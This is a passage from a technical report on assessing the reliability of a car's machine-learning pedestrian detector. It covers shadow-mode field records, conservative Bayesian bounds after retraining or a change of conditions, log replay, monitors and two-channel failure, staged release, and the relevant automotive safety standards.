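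Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each described by two numbers. The closest points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, so the square is divided into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). If a cell contains recorded points with different labels, they cautiously set its failure probability to 1. If a cell has no recorded points, they treat the network's most frequent answer there as correct, assuming that the network does better than chance everywhere, whereas most other methods would rely on the prior. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell would therefore get a perfect score there.

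An image has far more than two dimensions, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore use another neural network to compress images into a few features, and estimate the operational profile from those. This makes the calculation possible, but the result also depends on whether the compression keeps the details that cause failures.

Dong and colleagues' method takes its failure probabilities from tests, so it needs no record of the network's failures in the field. It does need a realistic profile of how the network is used. They assume that their data set reflects actual use, but acknowledge that training data often do not, because developers deliberately balance the categories. A shadow-mode log could supply a realistic profile if the cars upload a random sample of their driving and not just the scenes that set off a trigger.

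## Keeping the evidence after retraining or a move to new conditions

Suppose the carmaker has its clean year of 30,000 encounters and then retrains the detector, or starts selling the car in a country with darker winters. On a strict reading, the record is no longer valid evidence, because the retrained network is a new component and darker winters change the operational profile. Even Schäbe and Braband, who are lenient about other conditions, say engineers should usually treat a component as new after fixing a bug.

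Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this strictness is "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, only less so, and it is hard to work out how much less. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, practitioners often avoid the question by reusing the whole record or discarding it. If the carmaker discards it, every version takes another year, and reusing all of it repeats the mistake made with Ariane 5. One compromise gives the old record limited weight, based on a belief that the new version or setting is no worse than the old one.

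### The "no worse" belief

Several industries already reason this way. French railway law requires changes to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety, for example. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed the idea as a probability that an assessor can state:

Pr(*p*_new ≤ *p*_old) = φ

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the failure probabilities before and after the change, and φ is the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. The mathematics is the same whether the change is a new version or a new environment. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor looks for the least favourable joint prior for the two probabilities that agrees with φ and any other justified beliefs.

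The belief that the new system is no worse than the old one supports little on its own. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is then 11 percent, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. A thousand tests without a failure reduce it to 1.04 in 1,000, but no number of tests brings it below 1 in 1,000, because the new system may be no better than the old one. It can fall further if the assessor also has some confidence that the old system contains no faults. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) develops this approach. However, nobody could defend such a belief about a neural network that detects pedestrians.

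Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This is optimistic, although it seems cautious. Suppose the old system's failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the new system passes 1,000 tests. With that prior, the tests practically rule out 1 in 100, and the expected failure probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. But the new system might have improved only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests, so the expected failure probability would then be 2.8 in 10,000, about 27 times higher.

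### A winter record for a summer claim

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published in August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply the method to an automated car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car itself does not change. Their inputs are:

- 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000
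- 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving
- a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 summer scenarios

They report 84.4 percent confidence in the claim after 200 clean summer scenarios alone, and 89.9 percent if the car also has 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The gain levels off as the winter record grows. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

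These confidence figures seem too high for a worst case, because the prior below meets all their conditions and gives less.

| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Zero | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

With this prior, 200 clean summer scenarios give 82.7 percent confidence, and 1,000 winter scenarios raise it to 84.7 percent. The winter record is then worth about 160 summer scenarios, not far from the published 120. But confidence peaks at 85.8 percent after about 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls to 75.5 percent after 10,000, which is less than the 80 percent the assessor started with.

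Salako and colleagues had already found this effect with priors of the same shape, and *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains it. A moderately long winter record makes the second row unlikely, which raises confidence. A very long one shifts probability from the first row to the last, because a car that never fails in winter is the most likely to have a perfect winter record. But the car in the last row is slightly too unreliable in summer, and nothing the assessor said about the two seasons rules this combination out.

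The record from the old conditions can still greatly reduce the driving needed in the new ones. Salako and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to move its cars to a second city and claim, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause no more fatal accidents than human drivers. If the company ignored its record from the first city, it would need to drive 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatality. If it is 95 percent confident that the second city is no worse than the first, the most useful record from the first, about 460 million miles, reduces this to about 17 million by the researchers' formula.

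### A stronger belief and its ceiling

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that a stronger belief, which they call "unconditional improvement", removes the decline. Under this belief, the assessor has confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one *whatever the old system's failure probability was*, even if the old system was excellent. More clean operation of the old system then never reduces confidence in the new one.

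A clean record from the old system can raise the assessor's guaranteed confidence only up to a limit, which is the value the single-system CBI formula gives with φ in place of the prior confidence in the engineering goal. In the winter example, φ is 90 percent and the prior confidence was 80 percent, so even an unlimited clean winter record can replace only about 900 summer scenarios.

The number of clean encounters an assessor would require from the retrained detector depends heavily on φ. If the old detector has a very long record and the assessor has 50 percent prior confidence in the retrained one, a φ of 90 percent reduces the requirement from 32,700 clean encounters to about 8,300, and a φ of 95 percent reduces it to none.

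### What could justify the belief

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence. One is that the new system comes from a better development process, and another is that engineers have removed known defects. In either case, past projects can show how often such changes made a system worse. Adding an independent safety monitor gives stronger support, because the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed.

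Retraining resembles the removal of known defects, but it can change the detector's output on any image. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Such flips can affect even cases on which a model is highly confident. The new failure probability is

*p*_new = *p*_old − share of cases fixed + share of cases broken

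*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates why average accuracy does not reveal the flips by comparing two updates with the same net effect, one of which breaks 1 case in 10 and the other 3 in 10. Developers also can't easily predict which cases will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal reliably predicts this for language models.

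Retraining a good detector can fix only a few errors but can introduce many new ones. If the old version misses 3 pedestrians in 30,000, a new version that detects those three but misses four others is worse, even though it fails in only about 1 in 7,500 of the encounters the old one handled correctly. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject the worst-case belief that an excellent old system implies an inadequate new one. A milder form of that belief is quite reasonable for a retrained network, so unconditional improvement is hard to defend.

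The carmaker could get closer to it by keeping the old detector and running the new one alongside it, so that the car brakes if either reports a pedestrian. Apart from integration errors, the pair can miss only people the old detector also misses. This arrangement produces more false alarms and needs more computing power.

A better detector doesn't guarantee a safer car, either. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved five versions of a simulated car's controller during training and tested each with and without the same safety monitor. In traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often per kilometre than the second when neither had the monitor. With the monitor, the fifth crashed 18 percent more often than the second, because the monitor prevented 75 percent of the second version's crashes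 but only 60 percent of the fifth's. The controllers were all very unsafe, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would in real cars. The carmaker could see the same effect if retraining fixed misses that the radar brake already covers and introduced a few that it doesn't.

When the conditions change but the detector stays the same, the assessor can compare how often difficult situations occur in the old and new conditions. This is sound only if the failure probability within each kind of situation stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 5 pedestrians in 10,000 in difficult situations and 0.35 in 10,000 in easy ones. With the winter and summer shares from the August study, the average miss rate falls from 1.0 in 10,000 in winter to 0.77 in summer. But if summer glare doubles the miss rate in situations classed as easy, the summer average rises to 1.09, which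 is worse than winter even though summer has fewer difficult situations.

### A series of harmless updates

Doubt also accumulates over several updates. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that each of four updates did no harm, they can be sure only of at least 60 percent confidence that the last version is no worse than the original. Researchers on medical software call a gradual decline in performance over successive updates "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not limit the overall error rate.

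Statistical procedures can limit the accumulated error, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that their guarantees require the data distribution to stay the same over the whole period. Roads and traffic change, so they do not meet this requirement. A simple precaution is to compare every new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.

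### Replaying the log

For a silent detector, the carmaker may not need a "no worse" belief, because it can run the recorded images through the new version. The old detector never influenced the car, so the cameras would have taken the same images with the new version installed, and its output on them is what it would have reported on the road. Reviewers have already established where the pedestrians were and only have to check whether each new report came in time. If the new version handles all 30,000 encounters correctly, the record supports the same bound of 1 in 10,000 as before.

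The replay has to reproduce conditions in the car, including the image processing, the chip's calculations and any delays or dropped frames. It also has to start early enough before each encounter to fill the detector's memory. 30,000 ten-second encounters amount to only 83 hours of recordings, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The carmaker also needs a separate sample of ordinary driving to count false alarms.

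Selective recording is a bigger problem. Suppose the old detector missed 30 of 30,000 pedestrians, and the cars saved only the scenes in which it missed them. A new version that detects 20 of the 30 appears to have cut misses by two thirds. But it may also miss 40 pedestrians the old version detected, for a total of 50 misses, and the cars kept no recordings of those encounters. A log of the old detector's failures can't show these negative flips, so the carmaker has to keep the uneventful encounters too.

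### When replay does not restore the record

Encounters used for training are no longer evidence. If the carmaker trains the new version on the 30 missed pedestrians, that version will probably detect them in the replay, whether it has learned to recognise people in dark coats or has only memorised those images. The carmaker can reserve half the log for replay, but 15,000 encounters without a miss would only support an upper bound of 2 in 10,000 on the miss rate. It should divide the log by place and period, because the same crossing on the same evening could otherwise appear in both halves.

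Using the reserved half repeatedly also weakens the evidence it provides. Suppose engineers try ten versions whose miss rates are exactly at the limit the replay can support, so that each has a 5 percent chance of a clean result. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40 percent. Engineers should therefore use other data to choose the version and replay the reserved encounters only once.

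Planning and control are harder to replay because the recording stops matching the situation once the new planner would have driven differently, as in Wang's silent testing. Judging the planner's later decisions requires the counterfactual verdicts that Salako and Muhammad describe. When Terrosi and colleagues replayed their simulated runs, they let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before each recorded crash, so that an early false alarm could not slow the car and remove the hazard. This limit also excluded any accidents that false alarms might cause.

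The pedestrian detector has a milder version of this problem once it controls the brakes. Suppose the old version reported somebody at 30 metres and the car braked hard from 50 km/h. In the recording, the car reached the 18-metre deadline about 0.12 seconds later than it would have without braking. At 20 frames per second, this gives a slower new version two frames in the replay that it would not have had on the road.

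Old recordings can't be replayed as they are to test a new camera, because they don't show what it would have seen. Engineers can alter the images to imitate the new camera, but then they have to show that the altered images preserve whatever causes misses. Replay doesn't help with a move to a new country either, since the log contains only the old roads. In both cases the carmaker has to collect new data, perhaps with some support from a belief that the component will be no worse than before.

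### Drift and suspending the claim

Even without a deliberate change, the record becomes less relevant as streets and cameras age. Counting misses is a slow way to detect a rise in the miss rate. The fleet has about 82 encounters a day. If the miss rate rose to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, the carmaker would need about five weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. At twice the limit, it would need six months.

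The distance at which the detector first reports pedestrians gives an earlier warning. If this distance averages 40 metres with a standard deviation of 10, a week's average is accurate to about 0.4 metres, so a drop of 2 metres would be obvious. The carmaker can also monitor how often the camera and radar disagree, and how the mix of light, weather and road types changes. These measurements show that something has changed, but not whether the detector still meets its limit.

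*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that any equipment change, software update or expansion of the operating area can make past data less predictive. The carmaker should therefore decide in advance which events suspend the claim and what would restore it.

| Event | What remains of the old record | What restores the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same cameras | Recordings kept out of training | A clean replay |
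| New camera or image processing | Support for a "no worse" belief | New shadow-mode data |
| New country | Support for a "no worse" belief | Data from that country |
| A confirmed miss | All of it, with one failure added | About 47,000 encounters in total under the simple rule |
| Reviewers overlooked a kind of pedestrian | Recordings, but not the verdicts | A second review |
| Detection distance drops | Data from before the drop | Finding and correcting the cause |

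During a suspension, the carmaker can return the detector to shadow mode and leave braking to the driver and the radar brake, while continuing to collect evidence on the detector. The carmaker can later let the detector brake again, starting with a few cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this kind of staged release for new vehicle types.

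## From a component's record to a claim about the whole system

A car can be dangerous even if its detector misses only 1 pedestrian in 10,000, for instance if drivers trust the detector so much that they stop paying attention. It can also be safe with a worse detector, provided something else reliably stops the car when the detector fails. The carmaker's record describes only the detector, so a claim about the car needs further steps, most of which rest on evidence outside that record.

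### Closing the loop

Engineers call a component in shadow mode "open-loop" because its outputs don't affect its later inputs. Once the component controls the car, they do, and the component is "closed-loop".

For a planner, the difference between shadow mode and control is large. Suppose a planner steers 5 centimetres too far to the right every second. In shadow mode, a human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the planner starts each second from a good position, and the log contains thousands of proposals that almost match the human's path. When the planner controls the car, nobody corrects the error, and after 20 seconds the car could be a metre off, in a position that never occurs in the log. A good planner would steer back, but the log contains no evidence that this one does.

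Closing the loop matters much less for the pedestrian detector, because its report doesn't change whether a person is there. The carmaker can also account for some changes in behaviour when it analyses the record. If drivers come to rely on the new brake and approach crossings at 55 km/h instead of 50, the stopping distance grows from 18 metres to about 21. The log contains the distance at which the detector first reported each person, so an analyst can check whether each past detection came early enough for the longer stopping distance.

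Other effects are harder to correct for. Hard braking tips the car's nose down and shifts the camera image. If the car tilts by 1.5 degrees, a person 20 metres away appears about half a metre out of place. If the detector loses the person at that moment, the car might release the brakes. The shadow log contains such images only from the 300 encounters in which the driver braked hard. Even if the detector kept track of everyone in those encounters, the data would support an upper bound of only 1 in 100 on the probability of losing somebody during hard braking.

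The number of encounters can also change. If pedestrians learn that these cars stop by themselves and step out twice as often, the number of misses per hour doubles while the probability of failure per encounter stays the same. Nobody can observe this until the cars brake, which is a good reason to give the detector limited authority inside a safety envelope first.

### Multiplying two failure probabilities

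Inside the envelope, a miss by the detector is dangerous only if the envelope also fails to stop the car. The probability that both happen in one encounter is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(envelope misses, given that the detector misses)

Using the envelope's average miss probability as the second factor can give the wrong result, as the following invented figures show. The radar brake here is much better than the one in the adjudication example, which missed a tenth of all pedestrians.

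| Condition | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Envelope misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| No fog | 99% | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.000000025 |
| Average | | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000025 |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 1 in 10 million. The true figure is the average of the last column, about 2.5 in a million, or 25 times as high. Half of the detector's misses happen in fog, where the envelope also performs worst. So when the detector misses somebody, the envelope misses them too about 1 time in 39, compared with its average of 1 in 1,000.

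Even this calculation assumes that the detector and the envelope fail independently in fog. If the envelope missed everyone in fog whom the detector missed, the figure would rise to 50 in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the general problem. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too. For channels A and B, the probability that both fail is

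*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities of the two channels on each kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. In the fog example the covariance is about 2.4 in a million, almost the entire result. Assessors seldom know the covariance, and they cannot work it out from the two separate failure rates.

A sample safety claim from Bloomfield and colleagues depends on the same assumption. The claim is that two cameras, each of which finds 85 percent of vehicles, will both miss a vehicle only 2 percent of the time. This is correct if the cameras' misses are independent, and they require test results to show that independence. If the cameras always missed the same vehicles, the figure would be 15 percent.

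The carmaker could try to measure the envelope's performance directly on the detector's misses, but a good detector produces few. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the fleet records about three misses a year. If the envelope catches all three, the carmaker can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the envelope fails in at most 63 percent of such cases. To lower that bound to 1 in 39, the carmaker would need about 115 misses, all caught by the envelope, which would take nearly 40 years to collect. Staged encounters in artificial fog are a more practical source of misses.

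The result would also apply only to that version of the detector. Bishop and colleagues point out that engineers can't estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it monitors, and the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues support this.

Shared inputs make joint failures more likely. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that receives the same inputs as the ML component and predicts how risky the component's output is. Such a monitor may catch the component misreading a clear image, but dirt on the lens could mislead both. The carmaker's radar avoids that weakness but still has the problem of parked vans.

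### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood's interest in this problem began with the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might reasonably believe that its design contained no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", and replace its failure probability with the probability that it is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

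1. If channel B is perfect, the system never fails, because either channel can shut the reactor down.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed property of its design. It does not vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about it.

The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B, where *p*_B is now the probability that B is imperfect. This bound has no covariance term because difficult demands no longer affect both factors.

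An assessor does not know either number exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in a test because its designers misunderstood what the system was for, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such common causes with a separate probability *C*, which gives a bound of roughly

*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's estimates. They suggest that *C* = 1 in 100,000, *P*_A = 1 in 1,000 and *P*_B = 1 in 100 are plausible for a well-designed system. The total is then 2 in 100,000. Better channels improve this very little. If *P*_A and *P*_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of *C*.

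In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". An assessor's beliefs about the two channels remain linked in this case too.

This reasoning helps the carmaker less than it might seem to. Engineers could perhaps prove that the radar brake responds correctly to every echo above a certain strength, but they cannot prove that every pedestrian produces such an echo. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this distinction with an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and trigger a reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor worked as designed and blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. A monitored signal reflects the actual danger better in some cases than in others,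 so the link between the two has a failure rate and cannot count as perfect. For the radar brake, that part of the argument must still account for fog and covariance.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case, because a component can meet its own requirements while the system is in danger. For the car, a monitor could check that the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the stopping distance. This would be a stronger safeguard than checking whether the detector's output looks normal.

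### When the envelope blocks a correct output

An envelope can also block a component that is right. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. The computer meant to control the pumps could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

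The carmaker's rule that hard braking needs confirmation from the radar has a similar weakness. In the fog example, the envelope misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the radar causes these misses, then in nearly all of them the detector detects the person but the checker blocks hard braking. This happens about 400 times as often as the detector and the envelope both missing the same person. The detector's excellent record therefore does little to protect these pedestrians, although gentle braking may help and the car is no worse than one with only the old radar brake.

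Letting the detector brake hard on its own would solve this, but the car would then also brake hard for false alarms. The detector can miss somebody only when somebody is in the way, which happens about once in 40 hours, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Suppose it brakes hard unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of these events injures someone in a rear-end collision. That is one injury in 10 million hours, which is more often than the detector and envelope both miss a pedestrian.

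### From misses to harm

Safety targets for cars are usually set per hour of driving, so the carmaker has to convert its figures. With one encounter every 40 hours, 2.5 joint misses per million encounters is about 60 per billion hours. Multiplying the averages would have given 2.5 per billion hours. By the incident rates that Schlummer lists for ISO 26262, the lower figure would satisfy ASIL B and C, but the true one would satisfy only ASIL A. The mistake about fog would therefore let the carmaker claim a higher grade than the combined system meets.

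Not every miss causes harm, since the driver may brake or the pedestrian may jump clear. But the carmaker cannot estimate the harm by multiplying the miss rate by the severity of an average encounter, because misses may be most common where they do the most damage. At 80 km/h the detector has to report a person 42 metres away, compared with 18 metres at 50 km/h and about 7 at 30 km/h. The table shows invented figures for a car that nothing else slows, with an average of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters.

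| Speed | Share of encounters | Misses in 10,000 | Deaths per miss | Deaths in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 60% | 0.3 | 1% | 0.003 |
| 50 km/h | 35% | 1.2 | 10% | 0.12 |
| 80 km/h | 5% | 8 | 50% | 4 |

Weighted by share of encounters, this comes to 0.24 deaths per 10,000 encounters. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average severity gives 0.07, less than a third of that. The fastest 5 percent of encounters account for more than four fifths of the deaths, so the carmaker could remove most of the risk by not relying on the detector above 50 km/h.

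The carmaker also has to avoid counting the same protection twice. If it has accepted a lower ASIL because drivers usually brake in time, it cannot then reduce the miss rate for the same reason.

Leaving out severity is just as misleading in the other direction. In another sample claim, Bloomfield and colleagues use 110 disengagements (cases where automated driving ended and a human took over) in 1.4 million miles to support an upper limit of 89 crashes per million miles, apparently by treating every disengagement as a crash. Conventional cars in the United States have about two crashes per million miles, so this limit is too high to be of much use.

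Dong and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from a safety target for the whole system to a requirement for the ML component. They first search systematically for hazards, then use a fault tree to trace each hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The carmaker's limit of 1 in 10,000 would come from this analysis. Joint failures require the same care here, because multiplying the probabilities of two causes is correct only if the causes are independent.

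### Passing a guarantee to the next component

The detector reports to software that decides how hard to brake. Herd and colleagues propose linking such components by contracts, in which one component's guarantee becomes evidence for an assumption of the next. The detector might guarantee that in clear weather, at up to 50 km/h, it reports a person in the car's path while the car still has room to stop, in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters. The braking software assumes that it receives such a report, and guarantees to stop the car if it does.

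The failure probabilities then add up:

P(car fails to stop) ≤ P(no timely report) + P(braking fails, given a timely report)

If braking fails in 0.5 in 10,000 encounters with a timely report, the total is at most 1.5 in 10,000. Adding the bounds, unlike multiplying them, doesn't require assuming independence. The doubts also add, so an assessor who is 95 percent confident in each of the two bounds can be sure of only 90 percent confidence in the total.

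The contracts must also match in detail. The detector can meet its guarantee by reporting a person at 30 metres even if it then loses them for a second, but the braking software may need a continuous report. The contracts can also become circular. The detector's guarantee holds only up to 50 km/h, but another part of the software may choose the speed partly from the detector's reports. Somebody has to show that the car stays within that limit even when the detector is wrong. Otherwise, a detector error could lead the car to exceed the speed at which the guarantee holds.

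Herd and colleagues left combining contracts for future work. They prefer contracts to one statistical model of the entire car because engineers would find it very difficult to identify and maintain all the dependencies in such a model. Contracts make the work more manageable, but the argument still omits any dependency that nobody writes into them.

### Releasing the detector in stages

Some of the missing evidence can come only from cars that brake by themselves. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much operation a safe period justifies. They start with a prior probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, let *s* be the chance that it would have got through the past operation without a mishap. The assessor wants to know the chance of getting through a further period *k* times as long:

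[*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*^(*k* + 1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*]

Nobody knows *s*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value lies somewhere between the two extremes, because if *s* is close to 0, the clean record has practically ruled out a fault, and if it is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it will probably not appear in the next period either. The table gives the prior confidence needed for 95 percent confidence in a further period without a mishap.

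| Length of the next period | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the past | 50% |
| Equal to the past | 82% |
| 5 times the past | 92% |
| 100 times the past | 95% |

The periods are in total operation across the fleet, so a growing fleet uses them up faster. With 92 percent prior confidence, one safe year justifies five more for a fleet of constant size. If the maker adds cars at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the same year justifies about 17 months. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles complete a two-year pilot and the maker then adds ten a month, which reduces the justified period to ten months. If the maker adds only three a month for the first year, the period stays above 15 months.

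Suppose the carmaker has 82 percent prior confidence and wants each three-month stage to be no larger than all earlier stages combined. It could let the detector brake in the same 100 cars for the first two stages, then in 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. After 18 months, the detector could brake in all 3,000 cars.

The shadow-mode year does not count as past operation in this calculation, because the cars did not brake by themselves. It can only help to justify the prior confidence, which is all the carmaker has for the first 100 cars. The method therefore cannot guarantee 95 percent confidence for the first stage. The 95 percent applies to each later stage separately, and the guaranteed confidence over the whole programme is only the original 82 percent.

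A neural network is unlikely to be free of faults, but Bishop and colleagues also allow for a system whose failures are too rare to matter over the period in question. With fog included, 2.5 joint misses per million encounters means about a 7 percent chance of at least one in a year's 30,000 encounters. The carmaker therefore cannot be 95 percent confident of a year without one, even if all the estimates are right. Without fog, the chance is less than 0.1 percent, so the carmaker could begin with clear conditions and leave fog to the driver and the old brake.

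A single mishap reduces the confidence to zero, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but reducing it to zero becomes too severe as the fleet grows. A car that exactly meets its target has a 10 percent chance of a mishap by the time it has covered a tenth of the average distance the target permits between mishaps, and a 50 percent chance by seven tenths of that distance. From then on, the assessor needs a method that accounts for failures.

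### The claim in the safety case

The top claim in the carmaker's safety case is that the car is acceptably safe in its operational design domain when the detector can brake. The claim from the field record, at most 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, is several levels lower. In Bloomfield and colleagues' template, the claim about an ML sensor has two branches, one about its development and one about its performance in real and simulated trials. The development branch can supply the prior confidence, which the performance branch updates. A further claim has to justify the method of combining them, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as extremely important and technically challenging.

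Separate branches of the safety case have to show that the hazard analysis is complete, that the envelope works when the detector fails and that the carmaker controls later changes. Much of this argument is qualitative. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) argues that it is therefore not always obvious how much remaining risk a safety case has argued for. A precise bound for the detector can make the whole case look more exact than it is.

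Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as 30 confirmed misses in 30,000 encounters would. Others leave the claim possible but remove the support for it. Burton and Herd describe an approach that looks for doubts in the context, the evidence and the inferences of an argument. Applied to the carmaker's case, it might produce this list:

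| Where the doubt lies | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The car fails to recognise fog and lets the detector brake | Tests of fog recognition |
| Context | Drivers pay less attention once the car brakes by itself | Driver monitoring during the first stages |
| Evidence | Reviewers and detector overlook the same people | Checks with drones or staged encounters |
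| Inference | The envelope fails on the detector's misses | Joint tests in difficult conditions |
| Inference | Most misses happen at high speed | Separate counts for each speed band |

More shadow-mode driving of the same kind would tighten the bound on the detector, but it would not reduce any of these doubts, which are the largest.

The list may also be incomplete. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong. British assessors often set a lower limit on the failure probability they will accept as a claim for any system, commonly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and Littlewood and Rushby base their value of *C* on this practice. If an assessor adds 1 in 100,000 to the carmaker's joint miss probability, the total rises from 2.5 to 12.5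 in a million. Making the detector ten times better would then reduce the total only to about 10 in a million.

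## How certifiers and regulators use the evidence

In Europe, a type-approval authority has to accept the carmaker's safety case. This is a national body that approves a vehicle model or one of its systems before sale. Carmakers also hire independent assessors to check their work against voluntary standards. Current rules and standards that cover ML generally accept a field record as supporting evidence for a safety claim, but not as the only evidence, and they use field data mostly after release.

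The pedestrian detector is meant to control an emergency brake in a car with a human driver. UN Regulation 152 governs such brakes in Europe and requires the car to pass track tests with dummy pedestrians. A shadow-mode record cannot replace these tests. Field data matter more for automated driving, because no list of track tests can cover everything a self-driving car will meet.

### Standards for machine learning in cars

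ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for a person. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and validation of complete automated driving systems. UL 4600, a US standard, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address.

| Document | Where field data enter | Role of the record |
|---|---|---|
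| ISO 21448 (2022) | Clause 11, unknown scenarios; clause 13, operation | Supports the claim before release, then monitors it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | Clause 14.7, field data collection | Mainly counts after release |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Validation and field monitoring | Supports the claim before release, then monitors it |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Section 16, safety performance indicators | Supports the claim and can refute it |

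A safety performance indicator in UL 4600 is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The carmaker might use the number of late reports per 10,000 encounters. If the number exceeds the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, and the carmaker has to correct either the detector or the argument.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) lists field data collection, retraining and re-approval among the measures during operation. Its clause on assurance arguments covers categories of evidence (8.5.2) and the role of quantitative targets (8.6). A carmaker could present a shadow-mode record under that clause, but the specification has no separate proven-in-use route.

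*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector without using any field record. It divides the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles by the number it is expected to encounter. The result is the acceptable probability of missing any one sign, which is a failure probability per demand. The example then expresses the requirement in frames, so the detector must detect stop signs in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

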